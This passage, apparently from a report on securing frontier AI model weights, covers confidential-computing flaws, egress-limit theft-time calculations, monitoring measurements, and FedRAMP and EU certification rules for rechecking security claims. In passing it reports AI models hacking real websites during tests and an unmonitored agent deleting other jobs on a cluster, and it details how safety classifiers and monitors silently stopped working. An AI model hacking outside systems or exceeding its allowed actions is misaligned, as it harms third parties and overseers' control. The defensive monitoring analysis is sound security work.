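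A version number doesn't always show whether an update has been installed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a physical attack that AMD considered outside its threat model but issued updates for anyway. On EPYC 7003 processors, the update didn't change the boot loader's version number, so a verifier has to check a separate status field. A vendor may be able to reduce a risk it never promised to address, so developers should look for updates even after a vendor has declared an attack out of scope.

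A fix for one physical attack may not stop the next. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* describes the company's response to BadRAM, which was firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM creates the duplicates after startup. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work, reports that the new attack bypassed the earlier defences with a module that cost less than 50 euros.

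A lasting solution probably requires new chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by changing the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow. The paper concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

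### Is it reasonable to exclude physical attacks?

Intel explains that SGX's memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical access. It published this limit in 2021, so customers who read the documentation could have known that they still needed guards and locks.

The exclusion is sound where the developer controls the building. Suppose M runs at the developer's own site, where two employees must be present whenever anyone opens a server. To use DDRop, a criminal would have to get past both employees, install the interposer, and also take over the host's software. The TEE still protects the weights from a remote intruder who controls only the host's software, and the developer has separate evidence about the building's security.

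A TEE that excludes physical attacks from its threat model is much weaker when the operator is the feared party. Cloud providers sell confidential computing as a way to keep data secret even from themselves, but they already control the host's software and employ the people who open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker could get access. Such a TEE therefore doesn't resolve a developer's concern that its partner's management might take the weights.

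Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. It adds that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines use. This could stop a criminal from passing off a server in their own workshop as one of the partner's. It doesn't help if the partner is the suspected thief, because it only confirms that the partner controls the server.

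The claim about organised cybercrime falls between these cases. A criminal group could bribe one of the partner's technicians and take over the host remotely, even though the partner's management isn't the attacker. The group could easily afford the equipment, since DDRop's parts cost roughly a thousandth of the $170,000 or so that earlier research had estimated for a memory interposer setup. The developer's confidence in the claim should therefore depend on who can open a server, whether anyone watches them, and whether someone inspects the memory modules when new machines arrive.

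Intel also didn't issue a CVE entry for WireTap or Battering RAM, because it considered them out of scope. Many companies look for flaws with software that checks their systems against CVE entries, and that software would have missed both attacks. Since TEE.fail worked on fully updated machines, the attestation status wouldn't have changed either. A developer has to follow the research, or pay someone to do so, to learn about such attacks on the day they become public.

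### One disclosure, three conclusions

Fabricked shows how a developer should treat a flaw that a vendor does repair. Suppose the developer signed the illustrative claim for M on 1 January 2026, to cover one year. One of its sites belongs to a partner that uses AMD EPYC 9005 processors. For that site, the developer argued that SEV-SNP would keep the weights unreadable even to criminals who took over the host.

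AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the dates of the repair and the publication. The developer's and the partner's actions are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Researchers report the flaw to AMD |
| 26 November 2025 | AMD releases the repair for EPYC 9005 processors |
| 1 January 2026 | The developer signs its claim |
| 14 April 2026 | AMD publishes the flaw |
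| 28 April 2026 | The partner installs the repair |

On 14 April, the developer should first check its stored attestation reports. The fix for Fabricked raises the SEV-SNP firmware's version number to at least 5. If the reports had shown version 5 since December, Fabricked would not have affected the servers during the period of the claim. A server with old firmware should not be able to fake the newer version, because AMD's signing key changes with the version number. In this example, the reports show version 4.

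The developer should conclude that its argument for the site is wrong and was already wrong on 1 January. It can't conclude that the claim was false, because Fabricked requires control of the host and its boot firmware, and other controls may have kept criminals out. But if the developer has no good evidence about those controls, it no longer has enough support for the claim. It should suspend the claim for every site, since the wording covers them all, and tell anyone who relies on it in a safety case. It should also stop releasing keys to servers with version 4 and move M off them.

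After 28 April, fresh reports can show that each server runs repaired firmware. The developer should also replace M's encryption key, because someone may have read it, and delete the files encrypted with the old key. The developer can then make the claim again for the rest of the year if it has also looked for signs of theft and found none.

For the months before the repair, the developer can't rely on the virtual machine's own logs, because the attack can read memory without the virtual machine detecting it. Records of large data transfers are more useful, as are records of restarts and firmware changes, because Fabricked takes effect while a server starts. Most of these records belong to the partner, so they are poor evidence of whether the partner itself carried out an attack, but they are good evidence of whether outside criminals did, provided the criminals couldn't edit them.

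The developer can at least estimate which period was the most dangerous. Suppose there was a 2 percent chance that criminals controlled the hosts at some point in the 103 days from 1 January to 14 April, and a 10 percent chance that such a group could have used the flaw, since few people knew about it. The risk for that period is 0.2 percent. If the daily chance of control stayed the same for the next 14 days, but publication raised the chance of use to 50 percent, those two weeks add about 0.14 percent. The risk per day was therefore five times as high after publication.

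These figures would be very different if the developer feared the partner. The partner controlled the hosts on all 117 days, so the chance of control would be 100 percent, and the estimate would depend only on whether the partner knew about the flaw and wanted the weights. AMD released the repaired firmware in November, so someone who compared it with the old version could have found the flaw months before it became public.

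If the search finds nothing, the developer should report which records it examined, how far back they go, and that it found no sign of theft. It shouldn't say that SEV-SNP protected the weights from January to April, because it didn't. When XCA published Mior on 4 September, less than five months after AMD disclosed Fabricked, the developer would have had to start again with the same stored reports and a new list of affected processors.

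## Measurements that show whether the claim still holds

When researchers publish a flaw like Mior, a developer that has recorded which parts of its argument depend on SEV-SNP can quickly work out which sites are in doubt. It can prepare for other changes the same way, by listing everything that must be true for its claim to hold and choosing measurements that would show when something on the list stops being true.

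### From an assumption to a measurement

Take the illustrative claim about model M, which covers organised cybercrime, every site and one year. The developer can turn each assumption behind it into a measurement in five steps:

1. **List the assumption.** Copying M over the network would take a thief longer than staff need to notice and stop it.
2. **Name the defeater.** Copying becomes faster than the response.
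3. **Choose an observation that would reveal the defeater.** Software recalculates every day how long a theft would take, using the current limit on outbound data and the current size of the model.
4. **Set a threshold.** In drills, staff took up to seven days to stop a simulated theft. The developer doubles this for safety and sets the threshold at 14 days.
5. **Name an owner.** One person has to act if the figure falls below 14 days.

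"The limit is installed" would be a poor observation for step 3 because it would still be true after engineers raised the limit. The table applies the same steps to six assumptions, using illustrative numbers.

| Assumption | Defeater | Observation | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists every copy of M | An unlisted copy exists | Weekly comparison of the inventory with storage scans, large transfers and key use | One unlisted copy, or a site with no scan for eight days | Head of storage |
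| Only approved people can reach the weights | Someone can bypass approval | Daily comparison of system permissions with the approved list | One person who isn't on the list | Head of access management |
| Staff can stop a network theft before it finishes | Copying becomes faster than the response | Daily calculation of theft time, and a drill every quarter | Under 14 days, or under twice the slowest drill | Head of network security |
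| The developer repairs flaws before criminals use them | A machine that holds M has a serious published flaw | Age of the oldest unrepaired flaw on any such machine | Three days | Head of vulnerability management |
| Servers run approved software in confidential mode | A server fails attestation or stops reporting | Time since each server's last valid report | 24 hours for any server | Head of platform engineering |
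| Criminals are no more capable than the assessor assumed | Criminals adopt a method that the assessor expected only from states | Monthly review of published attacks, and a test break-in every quarter | One confirmed case, or testers who reach the weights | Head of threat intelligence |

Several of these measurements have a threshold of one failure, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. An average would hide a single failure. If 99.9 percent of 1,000 servers have the latest security patch, the one server without it still holds the same weights as the rest.

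The last row depends most on human judgement, because somebody has to read about an attack on another company and decide whether it would have worked against M. The developer can measure whether that person did the review on time more easily than whether they reached the right answer.

Some developers have not yet fully stated in public the assumptions their claims depend on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50 percent on stating its assumptions. The framework acknowledged that safety cases depend on many assumptions but did not specify them.

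### Safety cases that change with the evidence

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) introduced this approach for frontier AI. The developer keeps revising a dynamic safety case as the system and the evidence change.

Later papers take up the same idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for "through-life consideration" of what a system can do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a case whose structure evolves as its authors assess defeaters and find out what evidence they can get. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that future work could use "safety performance indicators", measured after a model's release, to update the probability that a claim is true.

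A simple calculation shows how such an update might work. Suppose the developer starts the month 90 percent confident in its claim. If the claim is true, all six measurements stay within their thresholds in 95 percent of months. If the claim is false, they still do so in 60 percent of months, because they miss many problems. By Bayes' rule, a month with no crossed threshold raises the developer's confidence to

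(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 93 percent

A month with a crossed threshold lowers the developer's confidence from 90 percent to about 53 percent, whereas a good month raises it only a little. A second good month adds even less than the formula suggests, because measurements that missed a problem in March will probably miss it in April too. If a sensor is disconnected and shows a good reading whatever happens, the developer's confidence should stay at 90 percent.

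### NIST's monitoring cycle

US government agencies have had guidance on this kind of monitoring since 2011. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) wrote *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, which NIST published as Special Publication 800-137. Private companies can use it voluntarily. It sets out a cycle of six steps, which a developer could apply to M as follows:

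1. **Define a strategy.** Senior managers decide how much risk of theft they will accept.
2. **Establish a programme.** Staff choose the measurements and how often to take them.
3. **Implement it.** Software and people collect the data.
4. **Analyse and report.** The owners compare the data with the thresholds and tell managers what they found.
5. **Respond.** Managers reduce the risk, accept it, transfer it to someone else or reject it, for example by removing M from a site.
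6. **Review and update.** Managers check whether the measurements and the strategy still make sense.

Under the guide, the people who run a system assess its controls and report its status, while more senior officials also judge whether the risk to the whole organisation is still acceptable. For M, the head of network security could report that a theft would now take nine days, but senior managers would have to decide whether the company can accept that.

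Dempsey and colleagues define an effective control as one that staff have implemented correctly and that meets the organisation's current needs. An outbound limit that is implemented correctly but is now too high would fail the second condition.

Even "continuous" monitoring takes readings at intervals, as the guide points out. If the developer measures outbound traffic once a day, a theft that takes 14 hours could start and finish between two readings. A measurement can also combine inputs of different ages. In the guide's example, a count of unauthorised devices might use a daily list of network addresses and connection rules that staff review once a year. A figure dated today could depend on a rule that nobody has checked for 11 months.

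Dempsey and colleagues also warn that collecting measurements from controls that nobody has assessed is like using "a broken or uncalibrated scale". A developer that monitors its controls continuously therefore still needs audits, because an auditor can check whether the monitoring measures what it should. NIST later published a companion guide, *Assessing ISCM Programs*, for judging whether a monitoring programme is effective and complete.

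### How long would it take to steal M?

The limit on outbound data, or egress limit, suits this approach because its effect is a number that anyone with the right inputs can calculate. The principle is simple. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. The time needed for a theft is

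size of the stolen copy / outbound data per second

Suppose M takes up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, eight times the one-megabit limit in the earlier example. A thief using the whole limit would need about 23 days. The last column of the table assumes that staff have a 20 percent chance each day of noticing and stopping the theft.

| Limit | Size of the copy | Time to steal it | Chance that the thief finishes |
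|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 0.6% |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2 terabytes | 2.3 days | 60% |
| 10 megabytes per second | 0.5 terabytes | 14 hours | 88% |

The first row meets the 14-day threshold and the other two don't. The daily chance of catching the thief is the same in all three rows, so the thief's entire gain comes from having to stay undetected for less time.

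A rate limit without detection would only delay the theft. At one megabyte per second, about 31.5 terabytes can leave in a year, enough for almost 16 copies of M.

The third row is realistic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly run models at half or a quarter of their original size, and shows that smaller weights take less time to steal. The developer should therefore base its calculation on the smallest copy that would still be dangerous, even if it stores only the full version.

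It also has to repeat the calculation, because legitimate traffic and models both change. At about four bytes per token, a limit of one megabyte per second allows 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 customers receiving 50 tokens per second each. If the number of customers doubles, engineers have to double the limit, and the theft time falls to under 12 days. Images use far more bandwidth than text, and a single one-megabyte image uses the whole limit for a second. The theft time also halves if the developer replaces M with a model half its size and keeps the same limit.

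Adding sites can also weaken the claim if each site has its own rate limit. With five sites limited to one megabyte per second each, a thief with access to all of them could take a fifth of the model from each and finish in under five days, even though each site's reports would show its limit working.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* acknowledges that strict limits can harm legitimate users, and suggests compressing the model's answers before sending them. Text compresses much more easily than weights, so this helps customers more than it helps a thief. If the answers shrank to a third of their size, a limit that supports 5,000 customers could support 15,000. The paper also suggests setting stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply.

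Anthropic gave similar reasons for its own limits on outbound data in May 2025. It described the limits as more experimental than its other main controls, and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights unnoticed. Building the limits had already helped, because staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

The calculation is reliable only if the list of exits is complete. It doesn't cover a stolen drive or a server that engineers have exempted from the limit. In the same report, Anthropic planned to improve its measurements of how quickly staff resolved exceptions to its controls. For M, the developer could record the age of every exemption from the outbound limit and treat each exempted connection as unlimited in the calculation.

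### Eleven months without an alarm

Anthropic's experience with another safeguard shows how a measurement can fail without anyone noticing. The company uses classifiers, programs that check a model's prompts and answers, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

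The cause was one setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. The log for those platforms would have contained no flagged exchanges, just as it would have if the contractors had never asked for anything dangerous.

The gap affected what contractors could get from the models in conversation and did not involve model weights. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later searched them with another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people test safeguards by trying to get past them. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

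The gap was open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. In August, Anthropic corrected its rating for the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. For about six months, anyone relying on the February rating was therefore underestimating the risk. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

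Tracking the time since the last flag could have revealed the gap. The 1,197 flagged transcripts average about 3.6 a day. If flags had arrived independently at that rate, the chance of a week without one would have been less than one in a billion. Red-teaming probably happens in bursts, and the original classifiers might have flagged fewer transcripts than Sonnet 5, so a sensible threshold would have been longer than a week. But months without a flag should still have prompted someone to check.

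A planted test would have been more direct. Each week, someone could have sent a request that the classifiers should block and confirmed that a flag appeared in the log. They would have needed to do this on every platform, because a test on the service that ordinary customers use would probably have passed throughout the 11 months.

The same could happen to the controls that protect weights. Suppose a "maintenance" setting exempts a server from both the outbound limit and the traffic meter. The dashboard would show less outbound data than before, even if someone were copying M. To guard against this, the developer can send a large harmless file out of each site and check that the alarm reaches its owner. It can also compare its own traffic figures with the network provider's, since one setting is unlikely to change both.

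### Missing data and small samples

People can also mistake a missing answer for good news. Suppose the developer of M asks the managers of its ten sites each month whether they know of any unlisted copies. Nine answer no and the tenth doesn't reply. A summary that reads "no unlisted copies reported" would be accurate but would hide that nobody has vouched for the tenth site. The developer can avoid this by treating a missing reading as a crossed threshold, as in the table's entries for storage scans and attestation reports.

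Small samples create a similar problem. In the August report, Anthropic described monitoring only 0.2 percent of some internal traffic in which its models used tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for another risk, misaligned models, all happened in that traffic. If 0.2 percent of requests are sampled at random, an incident made up of ten requests has only about a 2 percent chance of appearing in the sample. A report of no incidents should therefore include the share of traffic examined. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded this monitoring to cover most other forms of internal use of its frontier AI agents.

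In another case, Anthropic discovered unmonitored AI agents on a sensitive computing cluster only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so no missing files would reveal a theft.

### Who measures, and who sets the threshold?

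In most rows of the table, the owner also runs the control. The owner knows the system best but also looks better when the figures are good. Dempsey and colleagues allow assessors to come from the same organisation, provided they are independent of the system's operation. Operators can assess their own controls if an independent assessor validates the results. For M, someone outside the network team could recalculate the theft time every month from the original settings.

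Even an honest company may miss incidents because it didn't look in the right place. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites, but it began the review only after events at OpenAI, according to thezvi. In a follow-up letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked which models, dates and types of test the review had covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether there were only three incidents or whether there were others outside the runs Anthropic reviewed.

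Developers can also change the thresholds that bind them. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers. By August 2026, it applied to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concluded that its models might significantly help such attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but Anthropic was changing a threshold for its own models. Thezvi expects frontier developers to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

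Staff may loosen thresholds because false alarms annoy them. If the developer checks six measurements every day and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, its staff will deal with about 22 false alarms a year. After the tenth, an owner may raise the threshold to get fewer of them. This might be the right decision, but an owner who wanted to hide a real problem would make the same change.

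Anthropic's May 2025 standard for preventing misuse requires the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system is operating within the accepted range of risk. The companion standard for weight security doesn't include this requirement, but a developer could apply it there too. The developer would record the reason for each threshold before collecting data and have someone other than the owner approve changes. After a change, it could report results against both the old and new thresholds for six months, so that readers could see whether a good result came from better security or a looser threshold. The developer should also decide beforehand what it must do when a measurement crosses its threshold.

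Some measurements become useless even though their thresholds stay the same. Anthropic's clearest tests of whether AI can automate research no longer register improvements, because the models already score near the top. A security test can become useless in the same way. If hired testers use the same five techniques every quarter, the developer will learn to stop those five, and the results will stay good while criminals switch to other techniques.

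### Threats nobody listed

A developer can't choose a measurement for a threat it hasn't thought of. Anthropic's February report left out the human feedback platforms, so even perfect measurements of every risk it listed would have missed the 11-month gap.

A partial remedy is to list what the argument relies on but doesn't examine. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* does this for an invented robot company that uses an AI coding agent. Its list includes the underlying AI model as supplied, the internet, the company's other departments and the law. For M, the list might include the chip makers, the partner's hiring checks and the company that disposes of old drives. The developer may have no measurements for any of these, but it can ask once a year whether anything has changed.

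It can also estimate how much it has missed. Suppose two teams separately list the ways criminals might steal M. One finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, so together they have found 36. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the ways, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40, and neither team has found about four of them. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every way is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to list the obvious ones and overlook the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher.

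The developer can also use its own incidents as a check by recording whether a measurement revealed each one or whether staff learned of it by accident or from an outsider. If staff discovered three of the last five by accident, the developer should have less confidence in its claim, even when all six measurements are within their thresholds.

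## Events that should force a new check

A trigger is an event or measurement that the developer has chosen beforehand as a reason to recheck part or all of the claim. The developer has to decide how much to recheck when it opens a data centre, when it reads about a new flaw, when a measurement crosses its threshold, and even after a year in which nothing seems to have happened.

### Four kinds of trigger

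| Kind of trigger | Example for model M |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Ninety days have passed since testers last tried to get around the two-person approval rule |
| A change in the system | A copy of M is about to move to a building, or come under a group of administrators, that no assessor has examined |
| A change in the threat | Criminals use a method that the assessor expected only from states |
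| Adverse evidence | In a drill, staff don't notice a simulated theft until the copy is complete |

Of the four kinds of trigger, only time works when nobody has noticed a problem. A scheduled check can find a forgotten backup, for example.

One event can be both a change in threat and adverse evidence. When researchers publish a flaw in a processor, more people can exploit it, and the flaw was already there when the developer signed its security claim. The developer therefore has to look for past thefts as well as repair the processor.

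### Partial and full rechecks

In a partial recheck, an assessor re-examines the assumptions the event affects and reuses the earlier findings for the rest. If engineers raise the limit on outbound data, the assessor recalculates how long a theft would take and reruns the drill, but has no reason to inspect the guards again. In a full recheck, the assessor examines every assumption, including those nobody doubts.

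A developer should do a full recheck at least once a year, and whenever it extends the claim to a stronger class of attacker or a control shared by all sites fails. It should also do one after a series of partial rechecks, because two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

A partial recheck can make a claim look more recently checked than it is. If an assessor examined the whole claim in January and only the outbound limit in June, "last checked in June" would mislead readers about every assumption except that one. The developer should record a separate date for each assumption.

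### How FedRAMP sorts changes

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that its agencies use. It has two types of certification, Rev5 and 20x, and classes from A to D, with the shortest deadlines in class D. FedRAMP's legacy guidance, *Significant Changes*, uses NIST's definition of a significant change, which is one "likely to substantively affect" a system's security or privacy.

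Providers used to need permission for such changes. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that they could notify the government instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) contains the current rules, under which the provider sorts each change itself:

| Type of change | Examples | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Adding capacity, ordinary patches, new firewall rules | No notice |
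| Adaptive | A complicated software update, a new model in an AI service that is already approved | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data centre, replacing a critical supplier | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of verifying the change |
| Change of certification class | Moving from class B to class C | Get a new assessment |

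Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that providers previously had to give 30 days' notice of every significant change but now have to do so only for transformative ones. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change first and supply the notices and assessment afterwards.

These categories would work badly for model weights if a developer copied FedRAMP's examples as well as the structure. An engineer might record a tenfold increase in the outbound limit as a new firewall rule, which needs no notice. Adding capacity can mean loading M onto another thousand servers. A new model in an approved service needs notice only afterwards, even though losing its weights may be far more dangerous than losing the old model's. FedRAMP's examples make sense for protecting federal data, but a developer has to write its own for weights.

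### Checks between FedRAMP's assessments

FedRAMP also requires providers to keep checking that their security measures work, which it calls persistent validation. Its *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, written for a pilot phase, says this should prevent drift, meaning unintended differences between the service the provider planned and the one that is running.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the current intervals. Under 20x, class B providers must check their machines and software at least every seven days, and class C providers at least every three days. Rev5 providers in classes C and D must do so at least once a month. Anything that isn't machine-based, such as a staff procedure, needs a check every three months.

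Two of these rules would be especially useful for securing model weights. Under the first, an out-of-date description of a control counts as a vulnerability, so a document that gives the outbound limit as one megabyte per second would need correcting as soon as engineers raised the limit to ten. The rule would not apply to a document that says only "rate limit: installed", because that description would still be accurate. Under the second, a failure of the checking process also counts as a vulnerability, which would cover a disconnected sensor.

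FedRAMP recommends that providers reduce the risk from the most severe flaws in class D within 12 hours if attackers can probably exploit the flaw and reach it from the internet, within one day if they can probably exploit it but can't reach it from the internet, and within eight days if they probably can't exploit it. The time is counted from when the provider has evaluated the flaw, so a provider that takes a week to evaluate it can take over a week to act and still meet the target. A developer should count from when the flaw becomes public.

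These vulnerability rules became mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP links them to a directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that requires government agencies to follow its repair deadlines from 7 December as well.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires providers in classes B to D to have an independent assessment at least once a year. Rev5 providers can spread the assessment of some controls over three years, but the next assessment must include any control that failed. Assessors must confirm that a measure is in place and that it works. For a firewall, they would check its settings and then test whether it blocks traffic.

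FedRAMP (2026) requires class C providers applying for certification to have an independent assessment no more than three months old. An assessor can update an older assessment by reviewing only what has changed, but after nine months the provider needs a full reassessment. The nine-month limit could suit frontier developers too, although one that adds several sites a year might need a shorter one.

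### Common Criteria and the European scheme

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, and EUCC is the EU's certification scheme based on it. A laboratory evaluates a particular version of a product, and a certification body issues a certificate that normally lasts up to five years. The rules for what happens when the product or the threats change are called assurance continuity.

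*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a minor change as one that "does not adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate and a major change as one that "may" adversely impact it, so a change whose effect is in doubt counts as major. These definitions take account of specifications already widely used by countries that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates.

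Editorial changes are minor, and so are changes to the product's surroundings that leave the evaluated product unchanged. Major changes include altering the product to fix an exploitable flaw and weakening the controls that protect the development site, if weakening them could affect the product's security. Several minor changes can count as one major change if their combined effect on security is significant.

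*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out a procedure for handling changes to a certified product. The company describes each change and its effects, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. A minor change leads to a short maintenance report, and the certificate stays as it is. After a major change, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing any earlier results that still apply.

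Treating a repair as a major change could leave customers exposed while the laboratory reviews it. The scheme therefore lets companies whose patching procedure was assessed in the original certification install a patch for a critical flaw immediately, provided they send it to the laboratory within five working days. A developer should give its own staff the same freedom, so that M isn't left exposed while they wait for an assessor's approval.

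The threat can also change while the product stays the same. The laboratory then focuses on whether the product can still resist current attacks. If it can, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it can't, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

This reassessment largely depends on someone asking for it. National authorities also sample at least 4 percent of certificates every year. If they chose 4 percent at random each year, a certificate would have about an 18 percent chance of being sampled within five years. They choose partly by risk, so the chance is higher for some products and lower for others.

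### Suspension and withdrawal under EUCC

When a company learns of a possible flaw in a certified product, it has to analyse the effect on the certificate. If the flaw is residual, meaning that only attackers stronger than those in the evaluation could exploit it, the company has to keep monitoring it. For any other flaw, the certification body reviews the certificate if the company can repair the flaw, and has to withdraw the certificate if the company can't.

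For a claim about organised cybercrime, a flaw that only leading states can exploit would be residual.

For problems other than flaws, a company that no longer meets the requirements gets at most 30 days to propose a remedy. If it proposes nothing suitable, it faces suspension or withdrawal of its certificate. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, but the national authority can extend it to a total of one year. The company must tell its customers, publish the reasons as far as security allows, and stop advertising the product as certified. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired.

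If one certified product contains another, the maker of the inner product also has to tell the maker of the outer one about a possible vulnerability. M depends in a similar way on its cloud partners and on the chips in their servers, so a developer could ask for the same duty to report in its contracts with them.

### What binds AI developers

FedRAMP's rules apply only to the services an AI developer offers to US agencies, and EUCC covers products rather than a company's whole defence of its weights. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more relevant here. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

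A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The chapter lists materially less effective security measures as one such reason. The company must also update its report on a model when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

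The chapter therefore covers a serious loss of security, but only if the developer recognises it. The chapter doesn't list events that would require a new check, such as a new data centre, a published chip flaw or the departure of a security lead. A developer that considers its new data centre as secure as the old ones could do nothing until the next scheduled report.

Anthropic's current policy, with Risk Reports every three to six months, leaves a similar gap. It also binds only Anthropic, which can change it. Neither document has a public status, like EUCC's "suspended", to mark a security claim as in doubt in the meantime.

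### Four statuses for a claim

A developer could give its claim one of four statuses and decide in advance what each requires:

| Status | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every assumption has evidence that is recent enough | Runs M normally and can add copies at sites already covered |
| Under review | A trigger has occurred and its effect is still unclear | Stops new copies and sites, keeps all logs, and makes no changes to controls except repairs |
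| Suspended | The claim has lost its support, or the review has missed its deadline | Stops releasing keys to affected machines, removes M from affected sites, and tells everyone who relies on the claim |
| Withdrawn | Somebody has stolen M, or the developer can't restore its evidence in time | Stops using the claim and revises every safety case that depended on it |

The deadlines should take effect automatically. For example, a claim could be suspended if its review takes more than five working days, and the developer could have to withdraw it if the suspension lasts more than 42 days, the limit under EUCC. Otherwise a developer could leave an awkward claim "under review" for a year.

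As in the Fabricked example, losing support for one site suspends a claim that covers every site. The developer could write a separate claim for each site to show more clearly where the problem is, but the safety case would still depend on every claim.

A developer's options after withdrawing a claim depend on why it withdrew it. If it couldn't get evidence about one partner's data centre, it can delete M there and make a narrower claim about the remaining sites, provided it finds no sign of theft. If somebody has stolen M, a narrower claim can't help, and the developer has to plan for the stolen copy.

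Pausing the service is the most expensive response, and it doesn't always protect the weights. If a flaw lets an administrator read a server's memory, M remains exposed until the developer clears that memory, even if no customers are using it. A pause helps more against theft over the network. With no customers to serve, engineers could cut the outbound limit from 1 megabyte per second to 0.1, and copying two terabytes would take about 231 days instead of 23.

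### Three events in one quarter

In this invented example, M runs at four sites that share a total outbound limit of one megabyte per second. The developer signs its security claim on 1 January. Over the next three months, the developer opens a fifth site with a cloud partner, a chip maker discloses a critical firmware flaw, and the head of security leaves.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
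| 4 January | The developer sends the assessor its plans for site five | Valid |
| 15 February | Site five passes its check and receives M | Valid |
| 22 February | The chip maker publishes the flaw, and the developer stops releasing keys to that type of server | Under review |
| 23 February | Stored attestation reports show vulnerable firmware at sites three and five | Suspended |
| 25 February | Every affected server has the repair or no longer holds M | Suspended |
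| 8 March | Staff finish searching for signs of theft and find none | Valid |
| 19 March | The head of security resigns and leaves the same day | Under review |
| 24 March | Her successor has taken over all her duties | Valid |

The developer can plan for the new site, so it starts the check six weeks before any weights arrive. The assessor examines who can enter the building, who administers the machines, and whether attestation and logging work. The assessor doesn't need to revisit the guards at the other four sites, but does need to recalculate the theft time, which depends on all the sites together and can't be calculated from site five alone. If site five gets its own limit of one megabyte per second, the total doubles and a theft would take less than 12 days, below the developer's threshold of 14. Engineers reduce the new site's limit to half a megabyte per second, which raises the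 theft time to about 15 days.

The firmware flaw leaves no time to plan because it lets anyone who controls the host read protected memory, and the developer has no other strong evidence that criminals couldn't take over the hosts. Staff stop releasing keys on the first day, find the affected servers by the second, and finish repairing or clearing them on the fourth. They then have until 8 March to replace M's encryption key and search the logs for signs of theft. At site five they need to search only from 15 February, when M arrived, but at site three they must start from the day M first reached the affected servers. If the logs didn't go back that far, the developer couldn't return the claim to "valid" without other evidence for the missing period.

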